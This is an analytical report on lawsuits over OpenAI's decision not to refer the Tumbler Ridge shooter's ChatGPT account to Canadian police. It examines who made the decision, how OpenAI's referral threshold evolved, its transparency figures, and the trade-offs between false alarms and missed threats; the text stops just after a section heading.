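In April the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote that they had not yet identified the leaders who made the decision. By September they had named Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist who joined OpenAI's leadership as vice-president of global policy and is now its chief global affairs officer. Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* describes his job as shaping the company's political strategy. His team also handles public relations, so if he overruled the safety staff, someone responsible for OpenAI's image made a decision about public safety.

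Deidre Rushlow, who teaches seventh grade at the school, filed one of the September complaints. Her lawyers wrote that trained threat assessors had urged OpenAI to contact the RCMP but did not make the decision. Bond quotes their allegation that the decision was made "by Lehane himself, or by someone in his chain of command", and that Altman ratified it. The lawyers plead this on information and belief.

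The words "or by someone in his chain of command" show that the lawyers do not know which official made the decision. The allegation would be true whether Lehane personally refused the report or a junior press officer advised against it and others agreed. Some news reports left out this uncertainty. The Straits Times reported the claim that the decision was in Lehane's hands, and MLex's *OpenAI puts image over safety, new lawsuits contend in Canadian mass shooting* (2026) referred to public relations officials who overrode the safety team.

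The lawyers seem to base the allegation partly on a general practice. According to the complaints, Lehane and Altman sign off on whether the company reports a safety concern to the police. If that was the practice in June 2025, it would be reasonable to infer that they approved this decision too. This should be easy to check, because a company that refers users to the police would have records of who approved each referral. Finding Lehane's approval on other cases would make the allegation much more likely, but if his name appears on none of them, the lawyers would need direct evidence that he intervened in this one.

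"Ratified" is also vague. It usually means that someone approved a decision another person had already made. Altman could have done that by reading the shooter's messages and agreeing to stay silent, by accepting a one-line summary without questioning it, or by approving the referral policy months earlier. He would have known how dangerous his staff thought this user was only in the first case. MLex quotes the accusation that Altman and his team "knew what silence meant for the citizens of Tumbler Ridge". That goes well beyond ratification, and nothing in the *Journal*'s February article supports it.

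The global affairs team could have handled the case for an innocent reason. OpenAI seems to have had no direct channel to the RCMP, since it asked a contact in the provincial government for help reaching the force after the attack. In June 2025, an investigator in California who wanted to alert police in rural Canada might well have asked the colleagues who dealt with Canadian officials. An email to Lehane's team about the account would therefore not prove that public relations decided the matter, and the content of the reply would be much better evidence of who did.

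Lehane is not a defendant, but that is only weak evidence that he took no part. The plaintiffs might have sued him if they had strong evidence of his role, but they lose little by leaving him out, because an employer is usually liable for what its employees do in their jobs, and OpenAI has far more money than any one executive.

### Jason Kwon's reply

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the September complaints in an emailed statement to Bond the day the plaintiffs filed them. He accused one of the lawyers suing OpenAI of making false claims about its teams and about individuals "who were not involved in the process". He called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in "our original referral decision" or that OpenAI's investigators report to Lehane in any way. He also denied that the people who make these decisions fail to prioritize safety or that "political" or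 "public relations" factors play a part.

He said the investigators and lawyers who set and apply the referral standards report to Kwon instead, and that they try to spot signs of violence while protecting users' privacy. Specialists in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement inform the company's policies. He also said he thinks about Tumbler Ridge and its victims every day.

Kwon's denial that Lehane was involved deserves some weight. It is specific, and emails or sworn testimony could prove it false. A senior executive who invented such a fact during a lawsuit would put himself and the company at serious risk. The lawyers plead the opposing allegation on information and belief, and they include an alternative to it. The public evidence so far is weaker for the claim that Lehane personally made the decision than for the claim that some staff wanted to call the police.

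Kwon's statement about reporting lines proves less. The plaintiffs need to show only that Lehane or his team had to approve what investigators recommended, not that investigators report to him. In many companies, a department needs approval from people outside its chain of command. Kwon was also describing the organisation in September 2026, and in the statement as Bond reported it, he did not say whether the same arrangement existed fifteen months earlier.

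The denial about public relations is harder to assess because it concerns what other people were thinking. Kwon can truthfully say that the company's rules do not mention publicity and that nobody raised it with him. But he can't know everything that each person involved considered, and people rarely write down their worries about how something will look. As head of the two departments that handle referrals, he should know more about the decision than almost anyone else who has spoken publicly, but he also has a personal interest in how it looks, since criticism of the decision is criticism of his departments.

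In the quoted parts of his statement, Kwon did not name the person who decided against the referral, say whether the case had reached him, or mention Altman's part in it. He also did not deny the best-supported allegation, that reviewers had recommended calling the police. His phrase "our original referral decision" covers June 2025 but not what OpenAI told the public after the attack, when Lehane's team would normally have been heavily involved. Ann O'Leary, who wrote to the Canadian government in February, holds the title that Lehane once held.

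Kwon said that the professionals on his teams know that any working day may bring a choice they will "think about for the rest of their lives". This implies that investigators and lawyers decide on referrals themselves. The "leaders" in the *Journal*'s article could then have been managers within those teams, several levels below Altman, who might well have overruled their own reviewers without anyone from global affairs taking part. Neither the plaintiffs nor the *Journal*'s sources have offered this explanation, but it would be consistent with both the leak and Kwon's denial. The plaintiffs would then have a bad decision to point to, with no obvious link to Altman, the listing or the company's public image.

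### The records that would show who decided

The AutoInvestigator alert and the case file would settle how many employees recommended calling the police. They should show which label the system attached to the account, who read the conversations, whether anyone looked at the shooter's other online activity, and what each reviewer recommended. The claim that twelve employees were overruled is false if only two reviewers recommended calling the police and several recommended against it. If all of them recommended a call, OpenAI will have more difficulty describing the decision as an ordinary application of its criteria.

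The plaintiffs need the record of the refusal, showing who made it and when, to find out who decided. They also need the written procedure from June 2025, which would show whether that person normally had the authority. The strongest sign that something unusual happened would be if someone without that authority refused a case that investigators could have referred on their own.

The messages of Lehane, Altman and their assistants from those days would directly test the September allegation. A message from either man about the account would contradict the idea that the matter never reached him, but only its wording could show that he was concerned about publicity. If a thorough search found no such messages, Kwon's denial would be much more convincing but not conclusive, because people also talk in person and by phone, and companies sometimes delete old messages under routine policies.

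The reviewers could fill some of those gaps by testifying under oath about what they recommended, who answered them and what reason they were given. In a filing of 5 November 2026, the plaintiffs argued that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California, McIntyre reported. That is a practical reason to hold the trial there, because a San Francisco court can compel those people to testify more easily than a British Columbia court can. It also suggests that the plaintiffs now know, or think they know, who many of the reviewers were.

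OpenAI may be able to withhold some of the most revealing documents. Its legal department helps apply the referral standards, and American law generally protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. If an investigator asked a company lawyer whether OpenAI could lawfully give a user's conversations to the RCMP, the plaintiffs might never see the answer. The protection does not cover the underlying facts, such as who made the decision and when, and it generally does not cover business advice from a lawyer. The parties could therefore have a long dispute over whether the plaintiffs may read a lawyer's message warning about bad publicity.

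## OpenAI's explanation and the claim that it was a pretext

Since the story broke, OpenAI has given the same basic reason for its June 2025 decision to ban the shooter's account without calling the police. It says her messages broke its rules badly enough to justify the ban but did not show the kind of danger that would justify a police report. The plaintiffs treat this reason as a pretext that hides the real one. A pretext can look much like a rule applied badly but in good faith, so it matters what the rule was and when OpenAI first wrote it down.

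### The reasons OpenAI gave in February

OpenAI gave its first statements to news outlets in the days after *The Wall Street Journal*'s article. CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* quoted the company as saying it had found the account through "automated tools and human investigations". 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* reported OpenAI's explanation that activity qualified for a referral only if it indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

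OpenAI defended this high bar on grounds of privacy and distress. It told 1130 NewsRadio that people can find unannounced police visits to their homes distressing. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy puts balance between privacy and public*, it added that "overenforcement" can upset young people and their families. The shooter was 18 when she died, so she was 17 or 18 when OpenAI closed her account. The concern about young people could have applied to her if the reviewers knew her age.

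These are reasons for having a strict rule, but they don't explain why the shooter's messages fell short of it. O'Leary went only slightly further in a letter to Evan Solomon, the Canadian minister, writing that OpenAI had not identified credible and imminent planning "based on what we could see at that time". The company did not say in any of these statements what the messages lacked. The reviewers who opposed a referral may have taken the messages for fiction, or they may have believed them but seen no sign of a date for an attack.

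OpenAI had some decent reasons to withhold those details, including the police investigation. According to BetaKit, Solomon said he and the company did not go through the details of the case when they met on 24 February because the RCMP was still investigating. The ministers therefore heard how the procedure was supposed to work but could not judge whether OpenAI had followed it.

O'Leary's wording is also narrower than the test OpenAI had given reporters a few days earlier, which was an imminent and credible "risk". She wrote about "planning", but someone who is armed and enraged can be an imminent risk without having planned anything. If reviewers in June 2025 were looking for a plan, they applied a stricter test than the one OpenAI described to the press. The difference may only be loose drafting, but the plaintiffs' lawyers have good reason to ask about it.

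### From automated flag to referral

OpenAI described its review process most fully in a post of 28 April 2026. Software searches for signs of harmful activity using classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and other tools. Trained staff then read each flagged conversation alongside the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's behaviour, because software may detect a worrying subject without identifying what the user intends.

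The reviewers can dismiss the case, find a violation or pass it on for a more detailed review. If they see signs of serious real-world harm, the case goes to an in-depth investigation, which OpenAI reserves for "a limited subset of cases". Staff then rate the overall risk using "structured criteria". OpenAI notifies the police when it concludes there is an imminent and credible risk to others.

OpenAI's reviewers close an account if the user has broken the rules on violence, but they consider a referral to the police only if somebody may soon get hurt. A user who breaks the rules without seeming to pose an imminent risk therefore loses the account but isn't reported to the police, which is what happened with the shooter. OpenAI wrote that most enforcement, including bans for violence, stays "directly between OpenAI and the user".

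The Tyee (2026), a British Columbia news site, argued that the ban settled the company's liability while leaving someone with violent ideas "disconnected from any intervention pathway". OpenAI has since begun to add options short of contacting the police. In autumn 2025 it introduced parental controls, under which it may alert parents to signs of acute distress, and in April 2026 it was preparing a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. Neither existed in June 2025, so a reviewer who was worried but unsure had fewer options.

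The April post describes the process as it stood ten months after OpenAI closed the account. The in-depth investigation and its structured criteria may not have existed in June 2025, when the internal alert channel was less than six months old.

### The policy on users "planning to harm others"

The complaint in *M.G. v. Altman* quotes a policy on users who are "planning to harm others" from OpenAI's post *Helping people when they need it most*. OpenAI published the post on 26 August 2025, after the June 2025 decision, so Gebala's lawyers can't use it to show that OpenAI broke a promise it had already made to the public.

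In that post, OpenAI wrote that it sends the conversations of users it suspects of planning to harm others to "a small team trained on our usage policies", which can ban accounts. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company "may refer it to law enforcement". OpenAI used the present tense, so it was probably describing an existing practice, and its treatment of the shooter fits the description. If so, the policy supports the plaintiffs somewhat, because OpenAI's software had apparently placed her among these users. But OpenAI has people check these cases because the software can be wrong.

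The post probably helps OpenAI more than it helps the plaintiffs. OpenAI published an imminence test more than five months before the attack, when the public knew nothing about the shooter's account, so it did not invent the threshold in February 2026 to excuse itself. Its leaders could still have used a genuine rule as a pretext in this case. The post's use of "may" also left OpenAI free not to report a user who met the test.

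OpenAI also wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". It was already citing privacy to justify a policy that might lead to deaths, so it is less likely to have come up with this explanation only after Tumbler Ridge. But self-harm cases, where the user's own life is at risk, differ from violent ones, where silence endangers other people who have no say in the decision.

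In the online magazine Futurism that week, Al-Sibai described readers of the post as "incensed" that OpenAI was scanning conversations and might pass some to the police. Privacy objections to referrals were therefore widespread well before the shooting.

The same anger helps the plaintiffs with a weak point in their case. The publicity that executives allegedly feared would have been about OpenAI warning the police, which sounds harmless unless many users hated the idea of being reported. In June 2025, OpenAI had not yet published the August post, so many users might have first learned of the practice from a referral that became public. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way, and a fear of being accused of surveillance is different from a fear of revealing how many users are violent. Still, an executive who worried about users' reactions could have been thinking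 about both privacy and public relations.

### How the referral criteria changed

OpenAI has described its test in slightly different words on each occasion:

| Date | Source | What reviewers had to find | What OpenAI does then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI | "An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | It "may refer" the case |
| February 2026 | 1130 NewsRadio, quoting OpenAI | "An imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" | It can refer the case |
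| 26 February 2026 | O'Leary | "An imminent and credible risk", even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing | It would refer the shooter's first account |
| 28 April 2026 | OpenAI | "An imminent and credible risk of harm to others", with the same flexibility | "We notify law enforcement" |

The basic test hardly changed, but reviewers now need less detail to call a risk imminent and credible. Since the shooter's account would qualify under the looser rule, her messages in June 2025 probably lacked at least one of the three details O'Leary listed, and that counted against a referral. This is the closest OpenAI has come to a specific explanation, and readers have to infer it.

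According to O'Leary, OpenAI had started revising its rule before the attack. She wrote 16 days after the shooting that the company had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine the criteria. She did not say exactly when the criteria became more flexible.

After the attack, O'Leary committed OpenAI to periodically reviewing how readily its software flags possible violence and to being more open about its reports to the police. Solomon then spoke to Altman, and CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, wrote that their discussions reportedly centred on letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. OpenAI agreed to include Canadian mental health and law experts in the office that assesses threats, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. If those experts see individual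 cases, people somewhat independent of the company will be able to judge whether its stated reasons are credible.

Outsiders can't yet check O'Leary's statement that the old case would meet the new test, because neither the full criteria nor the messages are public. She had a political reason to make that claim. The day before, Sean Fraser, Canada's justice minister, had said the government would make changes itself if OpenAI did not act very quickly, and her answer implied that the company had already fixed the problem. However, the statement came close to conceding that the employees who wanted to call the police had been right. If OpenAI's main aim had been to hide a bad motive, it would have been safer to insist that the case had never been close.

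*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that Solomon had also asked Altman to review every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the RCMP. The results would be useful evidence about the June 2025 decision. If many of the old cases now qualified for referral, the old rule had been strict for everyone and the shooter's treatment was probably routine, but if hers was almost the only one, the rule would be a less likely explanation for OpenAI's silence.

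### What the police already knew

The day after the attack, Dwayne McDonald, the RCMP's deputy commissioner in British Columbia, said officers had apprehended the shooter for assessment more than once. In some cases, he said, they took her to hospital under the Mental Health Act (Q107, *Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

Police seized guns from the home about two years before the attack, and no charges followed. The shooter's gun licence expired in 2024, and she had no guns registered to her. McDonald believed the force's last contact with her was "some time last year", meaning 2025.

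This history makes OpenAI's silence look more harmful, because officers who knew it might have taken a warning seriously. But it is weak evidence of why the company stayed silent unless somebody there knew the history, and there is no public evidence that anyone did. O'Leary's phrase "what we could see" suggests that the reviewers worked mainly from the account. 1130 NewsRadio reported that the shooter had also posted online about psychotic breaks and an interest in mass shooters, but it did not say when, and the reviewers may have had no way to connect those posts with her ChatGPT account.

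Police had already come to this home several times, so another visit would probably have added little to the family's distress, which weakens one of OpenAI's reasons. OpenAI couldn't have known about those visits, but that is a reason for a lower threshold. A reviewer in California can't tell from a conversation whether the user is an aspiring novelist or a troubled teenager in a house from which police once removed guns. Local police can often find out by checking their files. OpenAI gave too little weight to this difference when it set its rule. That is a flaw in the rule, but it doesn't show that the company was insincere in following it.

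It is also unclear what a referral would have achieved. In Q107's *Tumbler Ridge school shooting suspect was 'hunting,' RCMP says*, McDonald said that one of the guns under investigation had never been seized before and that police were still trying to learn how the shooter had obtained it. The shotgun was unregistered and had never been seized either. Officers who acted on a warning in June 2025 might have removed the guns they knew about and missed others, or they might have found them all or arranged another psychiatric assessment.

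### What privacy specialists made of the threshold

Several Canadian privacy specialists who commented within weeks of the attack were, on the whole, more worried about companies reporting too much than about OpenAI's rule. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that the company's approach "sounds quite reasonable", although in hindsight it would have been good to report the shooter. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warned that low thresholds for reporting could expose users to police investigations "or worse". The same standards would presumably apply to emails, text messages and documents stored online.

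Geist thinks OpenAI should be judged on its processes and on "whether it properly adhered to them". That seems a fair standard, but nobody outside the company can apply it yet. Geist was commenting on a description of the process and did not have the shooter's messages, so his opinion supports the kind of rule OpenAI had, but not how OpenAI applied it in this case. He also criticized the secrecy and wants companies to publish their standards for escalating cases and yearly totals of their disclosures to police and government.

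Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia who studies internet policy, told BetaKit that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of the worrying material on platforms like ChatGPT, including messages from people with mental health problems. This is a good reason not to send police thousands of ambiguous conversations, but it applies less well to the shooter, because the RCMP had been dealing with her mental health for years.

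Canadian privacy law would probably have allowed a referral if OpenAI had thought the danger was imminent. Sharon Bauer, a digital privacy specialist, told 1130 NewsRadio that the law rarely allows companies to disclose personal information without consent, but makes an exception for an imminent risk of serious bodily harm. The Tyee quotes the federal provision, which covers "an emergency that threatens the life, health or security of an individual". A cautious lawyer might doubt whether the provision covers a user who seems dangerous but shows no sign of acting soon.

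OpenAI's threshold is close to this exception, so it looks more like an ordinary cautious rule than a way to keep cases from the police. Whether any law required OpenAI to report is a separate question. Bauer also thought there had been "some human error". That would mean OpenAI got the case wrong without having a hidden reason, which fits neither side's account very well.

Philippe Dufresne, Canada's federal privacy commissioner, similarly said at a conference in March that the country must protect people from "imminent harms" in a way that respects privacy and "includes appropriate thresholds", according to Global News' *AI regulation and Canadians' privacy in wake of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). He was discussing what platforms should have to disclose, and he did not endorse OpenAI's handling of the shooter.

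Dufresne later announced that four Canadian regulators had found OpenAI in breach of federal and provincial privacy laws, BetaKit reported. This is weak evidence of pretext, though the plaintiffs could fairly ask why a company that broke privacy law elsewhere was so protective of the shooter's conversations. Using people's data without consent is a different intrusion from giving a conversation to the police, and a company that does the first carelessly can still be cautious about the second.

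### Testing the claim of pretext

The plaintiffs' best evidence is that reviewers trained to apply the rule reportedly wanted to call the police. If those reviewers found the threat both credible and imminent, OpenAI's explanation would be hard to defend unless the company could explain why their finding did not count. But they may have found the threat credible without finding it imminent.

Much may therefore depend on what OpenAI meant by "imminent" in June 2025. The attack came eight months later, so the danger was not imminent in the everyday sense, but reviewers could not have known the date. The company's managers may have applied a poor rule correctly if "imminent" meant "within days", but they have more to explain if it meant something closer to "likely to happen unless somebody steps in".

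"Imminent" is vague enough to also allow for mixed motives. An executive who was honestly unsure whether the case qualified, and who also knew that a referral would bring trouble, could have settled on "not imminent" without lying. The plaintiffs would call this a pretext, while OpenAI would call it a judgement. This is more believable than a story in which leaders agreed that a massacre was coming and chose silence, but it would be difficult to prove, because the person who made the decision might not know which consideration had decided it.

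OpenAI has relied on the threshold and on privacy since its first statements, with the change from "risk" to "planning" as the main exception. This consistency counts somewhat in its favour, because people who invent a reason often have to change it as new facts come out. However, a large company with good lawyers can also keep a false explanation consistent.

The shooting itself is even weaker evidence of a pretext. Reviewers had to guess from written messages what a stranger would do, and a careful team applying a strict rule in good faith would sometimes fail to report a future killer. The plaintiffs need evidence that OpenAI departed from its rule or that someone had another reason for deciding not to report.

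The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI handled similar users at about the same time. If it had referred users to police over messages no more specific than the shooter's, its claim that her case did not meet the threshold for referral would look false. If it had consistently declined to refer such users, its decision in her case would look routine, although the plaintiffs could reply that the company had been concealing all of those cases.

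The written rule from June 2025 would also help test OpenAI's explanation, but the company is resisting one official attempt to obtain its policies. In February 2026, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for its policies and practices and for the chatbot's interactions with the shooter, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026). The commissioner's office says OpenAI did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. By 30 October, OpenAI had asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the order.

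OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits, so it has ordinary reasons to fight such an order, especially one that also covers a user's conversations. But OpenAI says in its defence that it followed its own rule, and it could support this by publishing the June 2025 version. The descriptions it gave in August 2025, February 2026 and April 2026 are summaries made after the decision.

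## How much violence-related conversation ChatGPT carries and what has been disclosed

OpenAI has never published how many ChatGPT users its staff consider a possible danger to others, the number the plaintiffs accuse it of hiding. The closest figure it has released is a count of its reports to police, published on 30 October 2026, 16 months after it closed the shooter's account and six months after the April suits.

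### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI wrote that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026" (July to September). Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that the company gave the figure in a post announcing new limits on ChatGPT, which will be able to end a conversation when somebody seems fixated on violence. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not name the countries involved, give a figure for any earlier quarter, or say how many referrals led to arrests.

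Roughly 200 referrals in a quarter is a little over two a day. That figure helps estimate the caseload that OpenAI's leaders allegedly feared, because O'Leary has written that the shooter's first account would qualify for a referral under the current criteria. If she is right and OpenAI applies those criteria consistently, the referrals should include every case the company now considers at least as alarming as the shooter's. There were probably fewer such cases in June 2025, when ChatGPT had fewer users, and a company as large as OpenAI could have handled a caseload of that size.

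The plaintiffs have two good replies. Executives did not have this figure in June 2025 and may have imagined a much larger one. The total could also be low because OpenAI decides which cases meet its criteria, and its managers may still refuse some of the referrals that reviewers recommend.

Publishing the number of referrals does not seem to have hurt OpenAI, but that number is flattering because each referral suggests that the company was paying attention. A count of the users whom reviewers wanted to report but managers did not would be far more damaging.

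OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt "violent plots" and linked to two news stories as evidence. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his young son and attacking the police. According to Rijo's summary, OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. The man was held for 54 days and released on 13 August with an electronic tag. His detention therefore began around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the quarter it was reporting on. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

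In the Brazilian case, OpenAI reached a foreign police force through the FBI, so the lack of a direct contact at the RCMP need not have prevented a warning about the shooter in June 2025. The farmer's lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, OpenAI can report a user without revealing those replies. That weakens Tim Marple's suggestion that the company avoids referrals because they reveal embarrassing replies, although the practice may have been different in 2025.

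### What OpenAI already counts

OpenAI publishes much larger numbers about other kinds of harm. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation, about 700 a day, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between January and June 2026. The center is an American clearing house that passes the reports to police. OpenAI also published a report on this work for the first half of 2025, when it closed the shooter's account.

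These reports are an imperfect comparison. American law requires them, and software can recognize many known abuse images, whereas somebody has to interpret a conversation about violence. OpenAI may also file several reports about one user. Still, this reporting operation is far larger than the one OpenAI's leaders allegedly wanted to avoid, and the company publishes the totals.

OpenAI also counts requests from authorities. In the second half of 2025, it received ten emergency requests for user data, which police generally make when they believe someone's life is at risk, and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Neither figure includes referrals, which OpenAI makes on its own initiative. The single disclosure is consistent with the company's claim that it is cautious about giving conversations to police, but OpenAI may have had no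 relevant data in some cases, or the requests may have been faulty.

OpenAI's figures on suicide are its most useful comparison for violence-related conversations. On 27 October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so the estimate implied about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are a tiny share of the total.

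A similar estimate for violence would be harder to make, because a careless measure would include people who write crime fiction, play war games or ask about the news. But OpenAI could define explicit signs of planning to hurt somebody, much as it did for suicide, and publish an estimate with a warning about errors. In June 2025 it already had software to detect such users.

The suicide estimate is also evidence that OpenAI does not hide every alarming number. OpenAI published it four months after the June 2025 decision, while a family was suing the company over a teenager's suicide. But the same announcement said that a newer model handled such conversations better, and OpenAI released the referral figure alongside new safeguards. The company seems more willing to disclose a problem when it can also announce an improvement. This is common in corporate communications and falls well short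 of concealment, but it means the public learns such numbers when it suits the company.

The same preference may explain why OpenAI regularly publishes case studies about scams and propaganda. For example, its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes criminals who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages to their victims. In these cases OpenAI can report that its investigators caught somebody, without having to explain why it did not call the police.

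Other technology companies publish figures on violent users. Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, took action against 1,134 accounts in Ireland for threats and violence in the second half of 2025. Snapchat users can threaten one another directly, so the figure is a poor basis for estimating how many violent users ChatGPT has. But it shows that a company can publish such a count for a small country without identifying anybody.

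### What remains unpublished

OpenAI's review process has several stages, and the company has published a worldwide figure only for the last of them:

| Stage | What OpenAI has disclosed worldwide |
|---|---|
| Conversations about violence | No figure |
| Accounts its software flags for possible violence | No figure |
| Accounts it closes for violence | No figure |
| Cases that get an in-depth investigation | "A limited subset", with no figure |
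| Cases in which reviewers recommend telling police and managers refuse | No figure |
| Referrals | More than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, with no figure for 2025 |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) noted that the October post does not give the number of accounts banned or paused, and found no way for outsiders to check the referral figure.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires more disclosure, including reports on how online services moderate content, broken down by type of violation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* accompanies data for the whole of 2025, so that data would include a European count of actions against violent use. The count would not show the worldwide total, and it would be a poor guide to how many people were involved, because OpenAI may take several actions over one piece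 of content and records some warnings as suspensions. Still, a company subject to this law can't expect to keep all its numbers on violent content private, whether or not it reports users to the police.

OpenAI has made promises to Canada but, as far as the public knows, has not provided totals. meadowlakeNOW, a Saskatchewan news site, reported that OpenAI had promised Evan Solomon, the Canadian minister, a report on the systems it was developing to identify high-risk offenders. Such a report would describe methods and would not have to include numbers. Solomon also asked Altman to recheck a year of flagged messages, as Osman reported in March. The recheck would have produced two of the missing figures, the number of flags and the number that deserved a referral, but neither Solomon nor OpenAI has announced a result.

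OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. According to Rijo, the first will cover July to December 2026, and the company has not committed to including account closures or referrals by country. Unless the first report adds older data, it will not show how many users resembled the shooter in June 2025.

### The attacks of early 2025

Gebala's lawyers argue that OpenAI knew by June 2025 that its users could turn violent. They cite three attacks from the preceding six months.

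The first was the Las Vegas explosion. Police announced on 7 January 2025 that the driver had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given information already available online and had warned against harmful or illegal activity. The company knew about this attack, since its investigator had looked for the driver's account.

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Florida's attorney general alleges that ChatGPT advised the accused man about weapons and about when and where he would find more people on campus. OpenAI denies responsibility. Most of the public learned of ChatGPT's alleged role only in 2026. But OpenAI has said that after learning of the shooting, it found an account it believed was the suspect's and gave the information to police. If it did so promptly, it knew of the connection before it reviewed the Tumbler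 Ridge shooter's account.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, Bond reported. The state accuses the company and Altman of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children, while failing to warn users that it could be dangerous. Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the university shooting. Prosecutors can usually demand documents before they charge anyone, so Florida may see OpenAI's 2025 rules on violent users before the Tumbler Ridge families do.

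The last attack took place on 20 May 2025 in Pirkkala, Finland, where a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school. He had reportedly used ChatGPT for months to prepare and to help write a manifesto. The manifesto drew attention in Finland soon after the attack, but his use of ChatGPT seems to have become widely known abroad only in 2026. OpenAI could have learned of his ChatGPT use by June 2025 from Finnish news reports or the police, but it would have had only a few weeks to do so, and there is no public evidence that it did.

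OpenAI knew of one case by June 2025, probably two, and possibly all three. That was enough to show that violent messages to ChatGPT sometimes come before real violence. Any executive who remembered Las Vegas should have found it hard to treat the shooter's conversations as harmless talk.

These attacks are much weaker evidence of how many dangerous users there were. Investigators started with a known attacker and looked back at what that person had asked ChatGPT, while OpenAI's reviewers had to start with a worrying conversation and guess whether the user would attack anyone. With hundreds of millions of users, ChatGPT was bound to have some violent ones, as search engines do. The reviewers needed to know how many users with similar conversations went on to hurt nobody. That number can't be worked out from three attacks, and OpenAI may not have known it either.

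### A hypothetical example

A hypothetical example can show why this missing figure matters. Its numbers are invented, except for the number of users, which is estimated from real figures. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and about 700 million in early August, so 600 million is a reasonable guess for June.

Suppose that software flags one user in 100,000 each week for possible violence. That rate is 150 times lower than the rate OpenAI later measured for signs of suicidal planning, but it would still produce 6,000 flagged accounts a week. If one in 1,000 of those flagged users were preparing to hurt somebody, there would be six such people each week, along with 5,994 novelists, gamers, angry teenagers and others who were not planning to hurt anyone.

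Under a loose threshold, reviewers report anyone they can't confidently dismiss. In a hypothetical case, that might be a fifth of the flagged users, including five of the six real planners. Under a strict threshold, they report only users who seem both serious and likely to act soon, which in the same case might be 12 people, two of them real planners.

| Hypothetical result | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
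|---|---|---|
| Reports to police each week | 1,200 | 12 |
| Reports to police each year | 62,400 | 624 |
| Real planners reported each week | 5 | 2 |
| Real planners missed each week | 1 | 4 |
| People reported each week who plan nothing | 1,195 | 10 |

The loose threshold would catch three more planners a week than the strict one, but also raise 1,185 more false alarms. Only one in 240 of its reports would be about a real planner, so police might stop taking the reports seriously. Under the strict threshold, one report in six would be about a real planner, but four of the six planners would go unreported.

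False alarms cause harm. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, told San Francisco police about a user who claimed to own a rifle and seemed to threaten the company's chief executive. The man said he had been joking, and police did not detain or charge him, according to *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by Dominican Republic Post. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models can't "reliably" tell whether a conversation is hypothetical or likely to lead to harm.

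A large number of flagged users therefore supports both sides' arguments. OpenAI can argue that a loose threshold would expose thousands of innocent people to the police, and the plaintiffs can reply that no company preparing to sell shares would want the public to learn of 62,400 reports a year. The number alone can't establish which concern motivated OpenAI's leaders, because both concerns grow with it.

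Where the shooter would have ranked among the 6,000 matters more. If she was one of the 12 most alarming users that week, OpenAI could have reported her under the strict threshold without also having to report the 1,188 users whom only the loose threshold covers, so the fear of a precedent makes little sense. If she was among those 1,188, the fear is easier to understand, but it is also more plausible that OpenAI honestly decided her case was not serious enough.

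The *Journal* reported that about a dozen employees debated her account. No team could hold a discussion of that size for each of 1,200 users a week, so her case was probably unusual, though the alert channel was new and staff may have argued longer over early cases than they would have later. The debate still fits the strict column better than the loose one. This supports the plaintiffs' claim that the shooter looked dangerous, and makes it less likely that reporting her would have committed OpenAI to reporting thousands of others.

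## The statements that the shooter was banned and evaded safeguards

Gebala's lawyers also accuse OpenAI of lying after the attack. They say the company never really banned the shooter, that she had no safeguards to evade, and that OpenAI tells people in her position how to come back. OpenAI made its statements about the ban between February and April 2026, after the shooting, so they can't have contributed to it. But if OpenAI lied about the ban, its other explanations might also be false, including its account of why it did not call the police.

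### What OpenAI said

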